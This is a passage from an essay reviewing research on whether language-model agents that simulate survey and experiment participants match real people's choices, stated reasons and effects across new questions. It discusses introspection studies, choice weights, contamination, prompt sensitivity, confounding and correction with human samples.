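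A shared topic between persona and question isn't enough on its own. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others, even though the twins' personas included party and ideology. Ahn and colleagues can't say whether the personas lacked the relevant information on the 29 questions or the model failed to use it. The studies differ in their participants, models and questions, so they can't isolate the effect of a two-hour interview. Peng and colleagues could isolate it by interviewing some of their participants, whose answers to the 19 studies they already have, and giving the transcripts to new twins.

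## Do stated reasons show what drove the choice?

In many experiments, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people were less likely to help somebody in distress when more bystanders were present. Nisbett and Wilson recount in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that the two asked participants in every way they could think of whether the others had influenced them, and participants persistently said no. Similarly, if the size of the crowd affected what the party guests did, they probably won't say so, and then it won't appear in a codebook built from their explanations. An agent could match a guest's stated reasons perfectly and still leave out a factor that affected the guest's choice.

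Overlap between a person's stated reasons and an agent's is evidence about what caused their choices only if both sets of reasons reflect those causes. Researchers can't assume that either set does.

### What people can report

Nisbett and Wilson doubt that people can observe their own reasoning. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everybody denied its influence when asked directly.

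Their explanation is that people who are asked why they did something judge which causes are plausible, using theories they share with everyone else. If so, an outsider should be able to give the same reasons. To test this, the researchers varied five facts in a job application, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee during the interview, and had women read it. The women judged the applicant and said how each fact had affected their judgements. Observers who hadn't read the application guessed how such facts would affect people.

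| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were right about intelligence, where the common theory happens to be right, but observers were just as accurate. Each correlation covers only five facts, so the exact figures mean little. The pattern still matters for simulations because a language model is in the observer's position. It has learned from many human explanations and can produce a plausible reason without any information about what led a particular person to choose. Even an agent that beats a shuffled control may be citing reasons that didn't cause the choice.

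The studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. A participant who overlooked one influence may also have been right about another. In one experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and were later asked, for example, to name a detergent. Such cues raised the share who gave a related answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. About half of the students who gave a related answer after seeing the cue would therefore have given it anyway, so a student who named Tide and said it was because their mother used it could have been right. Critics also objected to some of the statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the job-application study found evidence that participants had access to their own reasoning.

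### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Group averages can't show which student gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had picked it. For three pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead.

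Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. The figure rises to at most 26% if we include swaps they later claimed to have noticed. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. Some participants cited a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the substituted photograph was solemn.

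*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applies it to investments and pensions, and reports that many people miss such swaps even when researchers account for attention, engagement and social effects.

The experiment shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, but not that they usually do. Being handed the wrong photograph is very unusual, and a quick preference between two strangers' faces may have few reasons behind it. The more troubling result for anyone comparing rationales is that people's explanations of their real choices and of the swapped ones were so similar that a coder can't identify the genuine reasons by their detail or confidence.

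*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, a later paper, found people much better at reporting what drove their choices. Participants chose between options with several attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each one. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the paper's studies. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly described their whole method of choosing, two to three times as many as chance would produce. Decision scientists had expected people to know much less about their own weights.

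The results are compatible because Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that people had no reason to suspect, while the later study asked about attributes that people were deliberately comparing. Someone may know that price matters more to them than appearance without knowing that they favour whatever lies on the right. Still, a high correlation can arise partly because most people care about the same attributes, so a strict test would check whether a person's own report predicts the weight they give each attribute better than a stranger's report does.

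### When the explanation comes before the answer

Asking a language model to explain its choice can change the choice. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* examined this while comparing language-model agents with 843 Americans, who had said how much they would support affordable housing two miles from their home and an eighth of a mile away. Each agent's persona included a political party and whether the person rented, had a mortgage or owned their home outright.

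Three models answered in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a brief explanation, and the explanation followed by the choice. For each of the two formats with an explanation, the table compares 360 answers with the matching choice-only answers. Support is on a four-point scale.

| Model | Answers changed, explanation after | Answers changed, explanation before | Average change in score, explanation before |
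|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% | −0.16 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% | −0.01 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% | −0.36 |

Some answers would have changed between runs anyway, and the first column of percentages is the closest available measure of how many. When the models explained first, the share of answers that changed was higher than this by about 34 percentage points for Gemma and 17 for Qwen, but only 9 for Phi. Phi's average hardly moved because 15.3% of its answers became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive, so a researcher who looked only at averages would have missed the effect.

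The order affected the reasons too. When the explanation came first, Qwen mentioned distance more often by 32 percentage points, Phi by 34 and Gemma by 14. Qwen also mentioned affordability less and the neighbourhood more, while Phi expressed uncertainty more often. An agent's rationale overlap with a person can therefore rise or fall because the researcher asked for the explanation at a different point. The counts come from a keyword list, so they show what the agents mentioned, not how much it mattered to their answers. The people in the survey didn't answer in different formats, so the experiment can't show which format makes agents most like them.

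These were small models, but *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found related effects in larger ones. It had 20 models choose between gambles with no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a short mathematical justification. More than half of the models trained for mathematical reasoning chose very consistently across the three conditions. Conversational models changed more, and giving a one-sentence explanation moved most of them towards the gamble with the higher expected payoff. The choices of 360 people in the same study barely correlated with which gamble had the higher expected payoff (0.14). Asking an agent for reasons may therefore make it more rational than the person it plays.

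In a single scenario, asking for the choice before the reasons, as the procedure for coding reasons does, keeps the explanation from influencing the choice. With several scenarios, explaining the first choice could still influence the second. Collecting every choice before asking for any reasons would prevent that, but Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become less accurate as time passes. A reasonable compromise is to ask for reasons straight after each choice, and to have a random group of participants and a separate set of agent runs make the same choices without explaining them. If the explained and unexplained choices differ, the match rate should be calculated from the unexplained ones. Reasoning models complicate this because they generate reasoning before the answer even when nobody asks for an explanation.

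### Prediction and explanation

If the agent chooses before it gives reasons, writing the reasons can't influence the choice, but the agent may then write whatever reasons suit its answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) separates three easily confused achievements. A model *predicts* a decision if it gets the choice right, and it *generates a rationale* if it gives a coherent and plausible account. It *explains* the decision only if there is good evidence that the account identifies what produced the decision.

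Predicting a person's choice and explaining it plausibly doesn't establish what drove it. A system could predict Maria's choice from statistical regularities and then write a convincing story about it. It would pass tests of accuracy and plausibility even if the story had nothing to do with why she made the choice.

Reasoning that helps a model make better predictions is stronger evidence, but Wang identifies two remaining gaps. The written reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer, because models sometimes settle on an answer before writing much of their reasoning. Even an accurate record of the model's computation would describe the model rather than Maria.

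Wang therefore asks researchers to state exactly what the explanation is supposed to be right about, and to find evidence that reasons invented after the fact couldn't match. If a model predicts choices between gambles and attributes them to a dislike of losses, a researcher could describe the same outcomes as gains instead, or offer gambles for which dislike of losses and general caution lead to different choices. The researcher could also give a second model the finished choices and have it invent reasons. If those do as well as the original reasons, the original ones shouldn't count as an explanation. The researcher should also limit the conclusion to the kind of decision and the population tested.

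Wang answers the objection that people make up reasons too by saying that psychologists don't accept people's reports unchecked either. That seems right, and the model's task is harder because its account has to be true of another person, the one it is playing.

A stronger objection is that good enough prediction is explanation. If a model can forecast what Maria will do when the price rises, when a friend is watching and when the same loss is described as a missed gain, it is hard to say what else there is to know about why she chooses. Wang's own tests mostly consist of such forecasts. But the usual evidence is a high match rate on one fixed set of questions, which is a much weaker achievement. And a model that forecasts well might still give the wrong reasons. It might correctly predict that Maria will stop buying a product when its price rises, then attribute this to her concern for the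 environment. The best evidence about what drives a choice is therefore how the choice changes with the circumstances, which researchers can measure without asking anyone for reasons.

### Working out reasons from choices

To find out how much an attribute matters, a researcher changes it while keeping everything else the same. The researcher does this for each attribute and gives people and agents the same options, then fits the same statistical model to each group's choices and compares the weights.

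Suppose travellers choose between a slow bus and a faster, more expensive train. In a logit model, the probability of taking the train is

$$P(\text{train}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_t\,\Delta t\;-\;\beta_c\,\Delta c)}}$$

where $\Delta t$ is the number of minutes saved, $\Delta c$ is the extra cost in euros, and $\beta_t$ and $\beta_c$ are the weights on time and cost. In this invented example, the person's weights are 0.10 and 0.50, and the agent's are 0.25 and 2.00.

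| Time saved | Extra cost | Person takes the train | Agent takes the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | €1 | 62% | 62% |
| 20 minutes | €2 | 73% | 73% |
| 30 minutes | €3 | 82% | 82% |
| 20 minutes | €3 | 62% | 27% |

On the first three trips, person and agent behave identically because time saved and cost rise together. In the last row, the fare rises but the train is no faster, and the agent abandons the train far more often than the person does. Dividing the weight on time by the weight on cost shows that the person will pay about €12 to save an hour, and the agent only €7.50. A rail company that had tested the agent only on the first three trips would not have known that its forecast for a fare rise was badly wrong.

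The size of the weights also reflects how consistently someone chooses. If both of the person's weights doubled, an hour would still be worth €12, but the 73% would become 88%. Agents often vary less than people, so an agent's weights may all be larger than the person's even when both make the same trade-off. Researchers should therefore compare the ratios between weights too.

The housing experiment varied distance in this way. Moving the project closer reduced people's support by 0.465 points on average, and it reduced homeowners' support by 0.285 points more than renters'. Of the eight models tested, Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to this difference, with 0.242, but the agreement did not hold within political parties.

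| Extra effect of distance on owners | All parties | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.285 | −0.194 | −0.335 | −0.326 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.242 | −0.181 | −0.044 | −0.500 |

The agents playing Republicans barely distinguished owners from renters, those playing Independents exaggerated the difference, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. Qwen's overall figure also changed by 0.367, more than the whole effect, depending on whether the nearby or the distant project came first. For people, the order changed the figure by 0.036, which could have been chance.

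### How Americans spend a day

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XChoice*, compared weights in decisions about time. Their human data came from 4,307 participants in the American Time Use Survey, whose 1,440 minutes they divided into work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and other activities. Five language models received people's traits and divided up a typical day. The fitted model gives person $i$'s share of time for activity $j$ as

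$$s_{ij} = \frac{\theta_j^{\top}X_i}{\sum_k \theta_k^{\top}X_i}$$

where $X_i$ lists the person's traits, such as age, earnings and race, and $\theta_j$ contains the weight of each trait for that activity. Qi and colleagues set the weights for "other" to zero, so a positive weight means more time on an activity relative to "other". Taken literally, this makes the formula predict no "other" time for anybody, although people averaged 349 minutes, so the model they fitted must differ from the one they printed.

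Claude 3.7 was closest to people overall, and its weights for work had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with theirs. Qwen 2.5 had negative similarities for all three activities. Among the larger groups, the clearest gaps were for Black and married people.

| Weight | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, work | 0.216 | 0.059 | 0.075 | −0.008 | 0.163 | 0.002 |
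| Black, leisure | 0.164 | −0.053 | −0.100 | −0.119 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
| Married, work | −0.236 | 0.046 | −0.119 | −0.030 | 0.037 | −0.036 |
| Married, leisure | −0.249 | −0.180 | −0.210 | −0.106 | −0.017 | −0.063 |

These gaps may be related. Among people, the weights for being Black are positive and similar in size for all three activities, and the weights for being married are all negative. Since every weight is relative to "other", the simplest reading is that Black respondents spent less time on other activities and married respondents spent more, perhaps on housework and children. The agents gave "other" far too little time, so they were unlikely to reproduce either pattern.

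The comparison has further problems. The survey recorded one actual day, on which at least a quarter of people did no work, while the agents described a typical day. The published prompt doesn't mention marital status, so agents given only that prompt would have had no information about who was married. But GPT-4o's schedules differed clearly between married and single people, so the prompt actually used may have included marital status.

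Correcting one weight can also make another less accurate. When Qi and colleagues gave the models research articles on time use, GPT-4o's similarity to people on marriage rose from 0.276 to 0.741, but DeepSeek-V3's fell from 0.704 to −0.015.

The weights fitted by XChoice can show that agents link traits to behaviour differently from people, which a match rate could hide. But these weights don't show a person's reasons. A married person may work less because they have children to look after or because their partner earns enough, and the weights can't distinguish between the two.

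### Treats and necessities

The weights given to the features of the options are closer to what people mean by reasons. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested an economic theory about how such weights change. Shoppers may see a jar of jam as a treat in a farm shop but as a staple in a convenience store. According to the theory, those who see it as a treat give more weight to quality and less to price, so they are more likely to buy the expensive jar.

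The researchers gave 12 models about 140,000 choices between a standard and a premium version of everyday products. Some prompts suggested a treat, for example by mentioning a reward for a recent achievement or payment with a gift card, and others suggested a practical purchase. Every model chose the premium version more often when the prompt suggested a treat, on average more than twice as often. Earlier examples also affected the choices. Across seven of the models, the share of premium choices was 49% after eight examples of practical purchases and 74% after eight examples of treats.

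So far the models behaved as the theory says people do. Sun and colleagues then varied the premium product's price while keeping its description fixed, and varied its quality while keeping the price fixed. Leaving out control terms, they fitted

$$\ell = \beta_H H + \beta_R \log r + \beta_{HR}\, H \log r$$

Here $\ell$ measures how strongly the model favours the premium product, $H$ is 1 for a treat cue and 0 for a practical one, and $r$ describes the change in price or quality. The coefficient $\beta_H$ measures any general shift towards the premium product under a treat cue, and $\beta_{HR}$ measures how the cue changes the model's sensitivity to price or quality. The theory predicts that a treat cue makes shoppers less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality.

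Both changes occurred in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. In 12% both went the wrong way, and in 62% only one was right. If the two directions were independent coin tosses, both would be right 25% of the time, so the models show hardly any tendency to make the full adjustment. Individual models responded consistently to price and quality, but cues changed their sensitivity in different ways. When four Qwen models reasoned before answering, all four showed the predicted pattern for only one cue, which came close to stating what kind of purchase to make.

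This difference matters to a shop setting prices. If customers in a gift shop care less about price, the shop can charge more without losing many of them. An agent that merely has a stronger preference for premium products in a gift shop would give the right sales figures at today's prices but could be wrong about the effect of raising prices.

Sun and colleagues conclude that models and people make decisions through different mechanisms. However, no people answered these questions, so the evidence about people comes from the theory and earlier studies. The models also didn't play personas. If real shoppers and agents built from interviews answered the same questions, the shoppers might fit the theory less neatly than expected, or the agents might fit it better than these models did.

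### Checking reasons against weights

Fitted weights can mislead too, because they depend on the formula being fitted. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose between gambles, to the same human choices. Both versions measure attitude to risk on a scale where 1 is neutral and values near 0 mean strong risk aversion. One version put people at 0.04 and the other at 0.87, although both fitted the choices about equally well. People look very different from language models under the first version and much the same under the second.

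Stated reasons are a useful check on the weights fitted to a person's choices because the two are prone to different errors. A plausible but false explanation usually won't match the pattern of the person's choices, and a badly chosen formula can distort the weights without affecting what the person says. If the explanation and the weights agree, both become more credible. A researcher can run the same check on the agent, then compare its weights and reasons with the person's.

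In the train example, suppose the researcher asks the person and the agent what saving an hour is worth, and both say €12. The person's choices support that answer, but the agent's choices imply €7.50, so the agent has described the person's priorities correctly without acting on them. A company would do better to rely on what this agent says than on its simulated ticket purchases. Another agent might choose as the person does but give different reasons, in which case its forecasts would be useful but its explanations would not. None of these studies makes all the comparisons for the same people and their agents.

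Stated reasons also suggest what to test, since a fitted model has weights only for the attributes the researcher included. P1 said "I know her", so the researcher could write one version of the party with a friend and one with a stranger, then see whether P1 and the agent still step in. But if the guests are like Latané and Darley's participants, none of them will mention the number of onlookers, and the researcher will vary it only because earlier experiments showed that it matters.

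## Does agreement on tested questions carry over to new ones?

Researchers can check an agent only on questions that people have answered, but they mostly want to use it on questions that people haven't. Suppose a city's agents matched riders' views on last year's fare rise, and the city now wants to ask the agents about a night bus. It can rely on their answers only if whatever made the agents right about fares also makes them right about night buses. The agents may have matched the riders only because the fare survey's results were in the model's training data. Their answers may also depend on how the researcher worded the question or which version of the model was running.

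### Results the model has already read

Language models' training text probably includes many famous experiments and their results. Peng and colleagues suspected this when their digital twins reproduced a famous default effect but not a new one. Few researchers check for such overlap. Hullman and colleagues point out that of 53 studies Anthis and colleagues reviewed, only one compared models' predictions with people's on novel scenarios.

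That study is the best evidence that agreement can carry over to new questions. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between simulated and real effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. It was the working paper behind the archive of 70 survey experiments by Ashokkumar and colleagues, many of which appeared only after GPT-4's training data ended. Jessica Hullman, who opposes replacing participants with models, accepted in a May 2025 blog post that the high correlations extend to studies the models could not have read. But the experiments were all American, and she expects more distortion in effects that differ between groups.

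Another way to detect whether a model is answering from memory is to change a familiar experiment so that the remembered answer is wrong. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this to several classic games in a test suite called SILICA and ran 12 models through it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often turn down offers below about a third. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so a responder who wants the most points should refuse every offer below 40. Models rarely made offers between 30 and 40, where the remembered answer differs from the best choice under the new payoffs, so Bin Tareaf gave all the responders the same fixed offers.

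| Offer in the altered game | Response that earns most | R1-Distill | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 33 and 37 | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 45 and 50 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

R1-Distill, the only model in the set with special training in reasoning, was the only one to set the correct threshold for accepting offers. Qwen3-32B used the threshold people use in the ordinary game and lost up to 7 points per offer as a result. Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points when it could have had 40.

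No people played the altered game, so these results don't measure agreement with human answers. Some people might refuse 45 points out of pride, but hardly anyone would take 10 points over a guaranteed 40, so Qwen3-8B would be a poor stand-in for almost anybody. Qwen3-32B's line looks like a remembered result. People often defect in the last round of the usual prisoner's dilemma, and Qwen3-32B also defected in 32% of final rounds in a version where cooperating always earned more.

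A model can seem to be recalling a published experiment when something else explains part of its behavior, as Bin Tareaf found in another game. Agents met in pairs and tried to settle on a shared name from a list of ten. Six models agreed almost at once, but every agent had seen the names in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, five of the six models needed 75 to 129 meetings to agree instead of 50, so part of their speed had come from the shared order.

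### Twelve classic experiments

If agreement carried over easily, a model that reproduced one well-known finding would tend to reproduce others. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 12 published studies of individual judgement, strategic games and social psychology. The results here come from an updated version, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which scores 45 hypotheses that later human research supports. Ten models each played all 6,588 participants under four designs: no persona, an instruction to act as a participant, demographic facts, and demographic facts with a life story.

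The benchmark has two scores. The *Probability Alignment Score* (PAS) measures whether people and agents support the same conclusion. For each statistical test, the researchers convert the human data into a probability $\pi_h$ that the effect exists and the agents' data into a probability $\pi_a$. The score is the probability that both have the effect or both lack it:

$$\mathrm{PAS} = \pi_h\pi_a + (1-\pi_h)(1-\pi_a)$$

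If the human data make an effect 95% likely and the agents' data make it 10% likely, the score is $0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14$. Where the direction matters, the researchers use three possibilities (positive, negative or no effect) and add the three products in the same way. In the two-way version, agents whose answers give no evidence for or against an effect always score 0.5, so a PAS of 0.5 does not indicate moderate success. In the three-way version, such agents score 0.33.

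The *Effect Consistency Score* (ECS) compares the sizes of the effects:

$$\mathrm{ECS} = \frac{2r\,s_P\,s_A}{(m_P-m_A)^2+s_P^2+s_A^2}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between people's and agents' effects across tests, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the effects among people ($P$) and agents ($A$). Unlike a correlation, the ECS falls when the agents' effects are consistently too large. If human effects average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the agents exactly double every one, the correlation is 1 but the ECS is 0.51.

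The table shows the combination of model and design that did best in each field, and the one that did best overall.

| Model and design | PAS, judgement | PAS, strategic games | PAS, social psychology | PAS, overall | ECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, life story | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 Nano, demographics | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| GPT OSS 120b, life story | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
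| GPT-5 Nano, life story | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

The agents that did best on judgement did very badly in strategic games. Each field contains only four studies, so one unusual study can change its score a lot, but the gaps are wide enough that testing an agent on reasoning puzzles is a poor way to decide whether it can simulate a negotiation. Although the averages were middling, a quarter of the scores on individual tests were above 0.9 and 31% were below 0.1, so agents tended to either clearly agree or clearly disagree with people.

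Where people showed a positive or negative effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. The highest ECS for any combination was 0.29. In one study, students rated their peers as 1.71 points more comfortable with campus drinking than themselves, while the typical gap among agents was 0.63 points.

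These poor scores are surprising if memory of published studies is supposed to inflate them. The suite includes Tversky and Kahneman's framing experiment, in which people prefer a sure option when they read about gains and a gamble when they read about losses. The experiment is almost certainly in the models' training data, yet the agents often chose the sure option in both versions. Evidently, a model can be trained on a result and still not reproduce it when it plays a participant. So a researcher can't correct for contamination by subtracting a fixed amount from the score on every famous study.

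Improving the persona for one kind of question can also make it worse for another. Adding life stories to demographic facts raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on judgement from 0.62 to 0.67 but cut its score on strategic games from 0.45 to 0.20. Across all ten models, life stories clearly helped with 15 hypotheses and clearly hurt with 11. A developer who tuned a persona using only the first group would not find out that life stories hurt with the second.

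### After the first round

Even within a single game, early agreement may not last. In the public goods game, people usually begin by giving about half their money to the shared pot and give less as the rounds go on. Eight of the 11 models with enough data in SILICA started close to the human figure, but by the tenth round none was close. Of the 11, seven were giving more than at the start, three had not changed and one was giving less. An old, simple rule, under which each player gives roughly what others gave before, reproduced the human decline better than any of the models.

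Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, found a similar drop in agreement during crisis exercises at American universities. Each group of students played a government, company or other organisation in a scenario about the Arctic, the Middle East, Taiwan or a wildfire. In each round, it chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, received the same briefings and menus. The models matched 25% to 54% of the students' choices in round one and 16% to 33% in round two.

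Random guessing would match 17% to 33% of choices, depending on how many options the menu had, so the models did little or no better than chance in round two.

The fall is harder to interpret because the wildfire exercise, where models and students agreed most, had only one round, so its easier choices count only in the first set of figures. Round one covered 63 decisions and round two covered 45. Six wildfire organisations with three choices each would account for the difference of 18. Gemini matched 34 of the 63. If it matched all 18 wildfire choices, it matched only 16 of the other 45, or 36%, which is hardly better than its 33% in round two. The true figure is probably higher, but measuring how much agreement fell would require comparing the same three scenarios in both rounds.

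Only one group of students played each role, so nobody knows how often a second group would have made the same choices. Agreement between human groups might also drop by the second round, because groups that made different first moves could be facing quite different situations.

### Changing the format or the model

A new question usually comes with a new layout, and a layout that means nothing to a person can change a model's answers. In SILICA, listing the two actions of a prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order cut cooperation by Qwen3-14B by 58 percentage points. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote the same persona, a strategic player who wants to earn as much as possible, in different formats, such as a paragraph and a table. The choice of format changed GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation by up to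 76 points, but the same change moved another model's rate by only one point.

Most changes of format have smaller effects. In SILICA, only 8 of 71 changes that left the information the same had a statistically significant effect on behaviour, compared with 56 of 111 changes to the content, such as giving the agent a selfish persona. But these totals don't show which layout will cause trouble for a particular model, so researchers should vary the layout as well as the phrasing.

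Results can also stop holding when a company replaces its model, and a firm may be selling answers from a different model within months of validating its agents. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, while Qwen2.5-7B, a later release of about the same size, cooperated in all of them. Liu and colleagues had to use Grok 4.3 for one study with one design in their benchmark because Grok 4.1 Fast went out of service.

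Repeating the simulation doesn't solve this problem. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research centre's blog post, describes a study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr that ran a survey on plant-based meat three times, a week apart. The researchers collected three samples of people and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. They checked how often results from one week held up in the others.

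| Respondents | Consistency between weeks |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, whole batch from one prompt | 0.59 |
| Synthetic, built up one after another | 0.75 |
| Synthetic, varied personas first, then a larger sample | 0.86 |
| People | 0.87 |

The last synthetic method was as consistent as people, but its answers were hardly any closer to theirs. Average agreement with the human samples stayed below 0.50 in nearly every synthetic condition. Basic preferences and demographics were the most stable, while relationships between variables, which a marketing department may care about most, were much less stable. If a company repeats a simulated survey and gets the same answer, that shows the method is stable, but any bias in the method will have been repeated too.

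### When the treatment changes the person

Simulated experiments pose a further difficulty, because the treatment can change the person the model plays. In a real experiment, random assignment gives both groups the same mix of people. Researchers running a simulated experiment can try to match the groups even more closely by giving both treatments to agents with identical personas. But Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that the model can still play a different person under each treatment.

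Their example compares two health coaches. The model plays a user described only as a 30-year-old man. One coach talks about exercise in technical terms, and the other talks more generally. In the text that models learn from, people who have technical conversations about exercise are often serious athletes. The model will therefore tend to write as an athlete with the technical coach and as someone less active with the other.

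Some invented numbers show what this does to the result. Suppose that athletes rate any coach 3 out of 5 and less active men rate any coach 4, so the coaches are equally good. If the model plays an athlete in 80% of the technical conversations and 30% of the general ones, the average ratings are

$$0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 4 = 3.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3 \times 3 + 0.7 \times 4 = 3.7$$

The general coach appears to be better by half a point, although no user would have given the two coaches different ratings. In symbols, the simulation calculates

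$$E[Y \mid a, L] = \sum_x E[Y \mid a, x, L]\;P(x \mid a, L)$$

where $Y$ is the rating, $a$ the treatment, $L$ the facts in the persona and $x$ everything the persona leaves out. In a randomised experiment, the last term would be $P(x \mid L)$, which is the same for both treatments. Statisticians call the resulting error *confounding*. It can make an effect look larger or smaller than it is, and a good match between agents and people before the treatment gives no protection against it.

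Lin and colleagues test for confounding by asking the agent about something the treatment can't change, such as race. If the answers differ between treatments, the model is playing different people. They tried this with opinion questions that followed a leading statement, and with conversations in which an AI assistant praised or criticised a book or film. The answers differed in most cases, although two of the smaller or older models showed very little change on films. Some of their other checks are less convincing, because a leading statement might really change which party somebody claims to support. Small samples also produce some difference by chance.

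Lin and colleagues' remedy is to ask the agent for missing facts under both treatments, pick one of the answers at random and add it to the persona for both. Facts closely related to the topic usually reduced the difference. Region, income, education and marital status sometimes increased it at first, and these are the facts researchers most often put into personas. The estimated effects stabilized as the personas grew, but no people took part in the experiments, so nobody knows whether the estimates are correct. A digital twin based on a long interview leaves the model less to fill in and may drift less, but Lin and colleagues tested only short personas.

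### Going on without people

Researchers disagree about what to do with agents that are often right and sometimes badly wrong. Some would show that agents and people give interchangeable answers to one set of questions, then use agents alone for related questions. They can point to the survey experiments whose results GPT-4 predicted without having seen them. Training on human data may also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on individual answers from past experiments, and its predictions for completely new studies came 36% closer to the distributions of human answers. According to Stanford HAI's *social science moves in silico*, Anthis expects substantial improvements from as little as one more year of work.

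Hullman and colleagues, who consider such evidence too weak for confirmatory research, name two conditions for safely replacing people with a model. The model must not have been trained on the test questions, and its errors must be unrelated to whatever the researcher is studying. The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose agents predict the average donation correctly, but guess slightly too high for one party's supporters and slightly too low for the other's. Their estimate of the difference between the parties would then be wrong.

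Small errors in a model's answers can seriously distort a regression that uses them. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but a regression using its labels had a bias of about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. In a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues, simulated voters' average feelings about political groups were close to those of real voters, but 48% of the regression coefficients differed significantly from the human ones and 32% had the opposite sign, according to *synthetic respondents*, an online table of the literature.

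Agents may also show effects that don't exist in people. In another study that Hullman and colleagues describe, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 experiments, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A company that tests ten useless slogans on agents like these could wrongly conclude that eight of them work.

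A narrower version of the first approach is easier to defend. The researcher lists every scenario in advance, for instance every combination of four fares, three delays and two kinds of ticket. People answer a random selection of these 24 scenarios, and the agents' accuracy on that selection is a fair estimate of their accuracy on the whole list. This works even if some of the scenarios were in the model's training data, provided the researcher doesn't use the same selection to improve the prompts. The estimate doesn't apply to scenarios that aren't on the list, such as one involving a night bus.

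### Correcting the agents with a human sample

The alternative is to keep asking some people and use their answers to correct the agents'. Suppose $n$ people answer a question and so do their agents, and that a researcher also simulates $N$ more people from the same population. The corrected estimate is the mean answer of the $N$ agents plus the mean difference between person and agent in the human sample:

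$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)$$

Here $Y_i$ is a person's answer, and $f_i$ and $f_j$ are agents' answers. If the agents are 30 points too high on average, the second term subtracts 30 points, so the estimate is right on average however bad the agents are. The quality of the agents affects only its precision:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{n}$$

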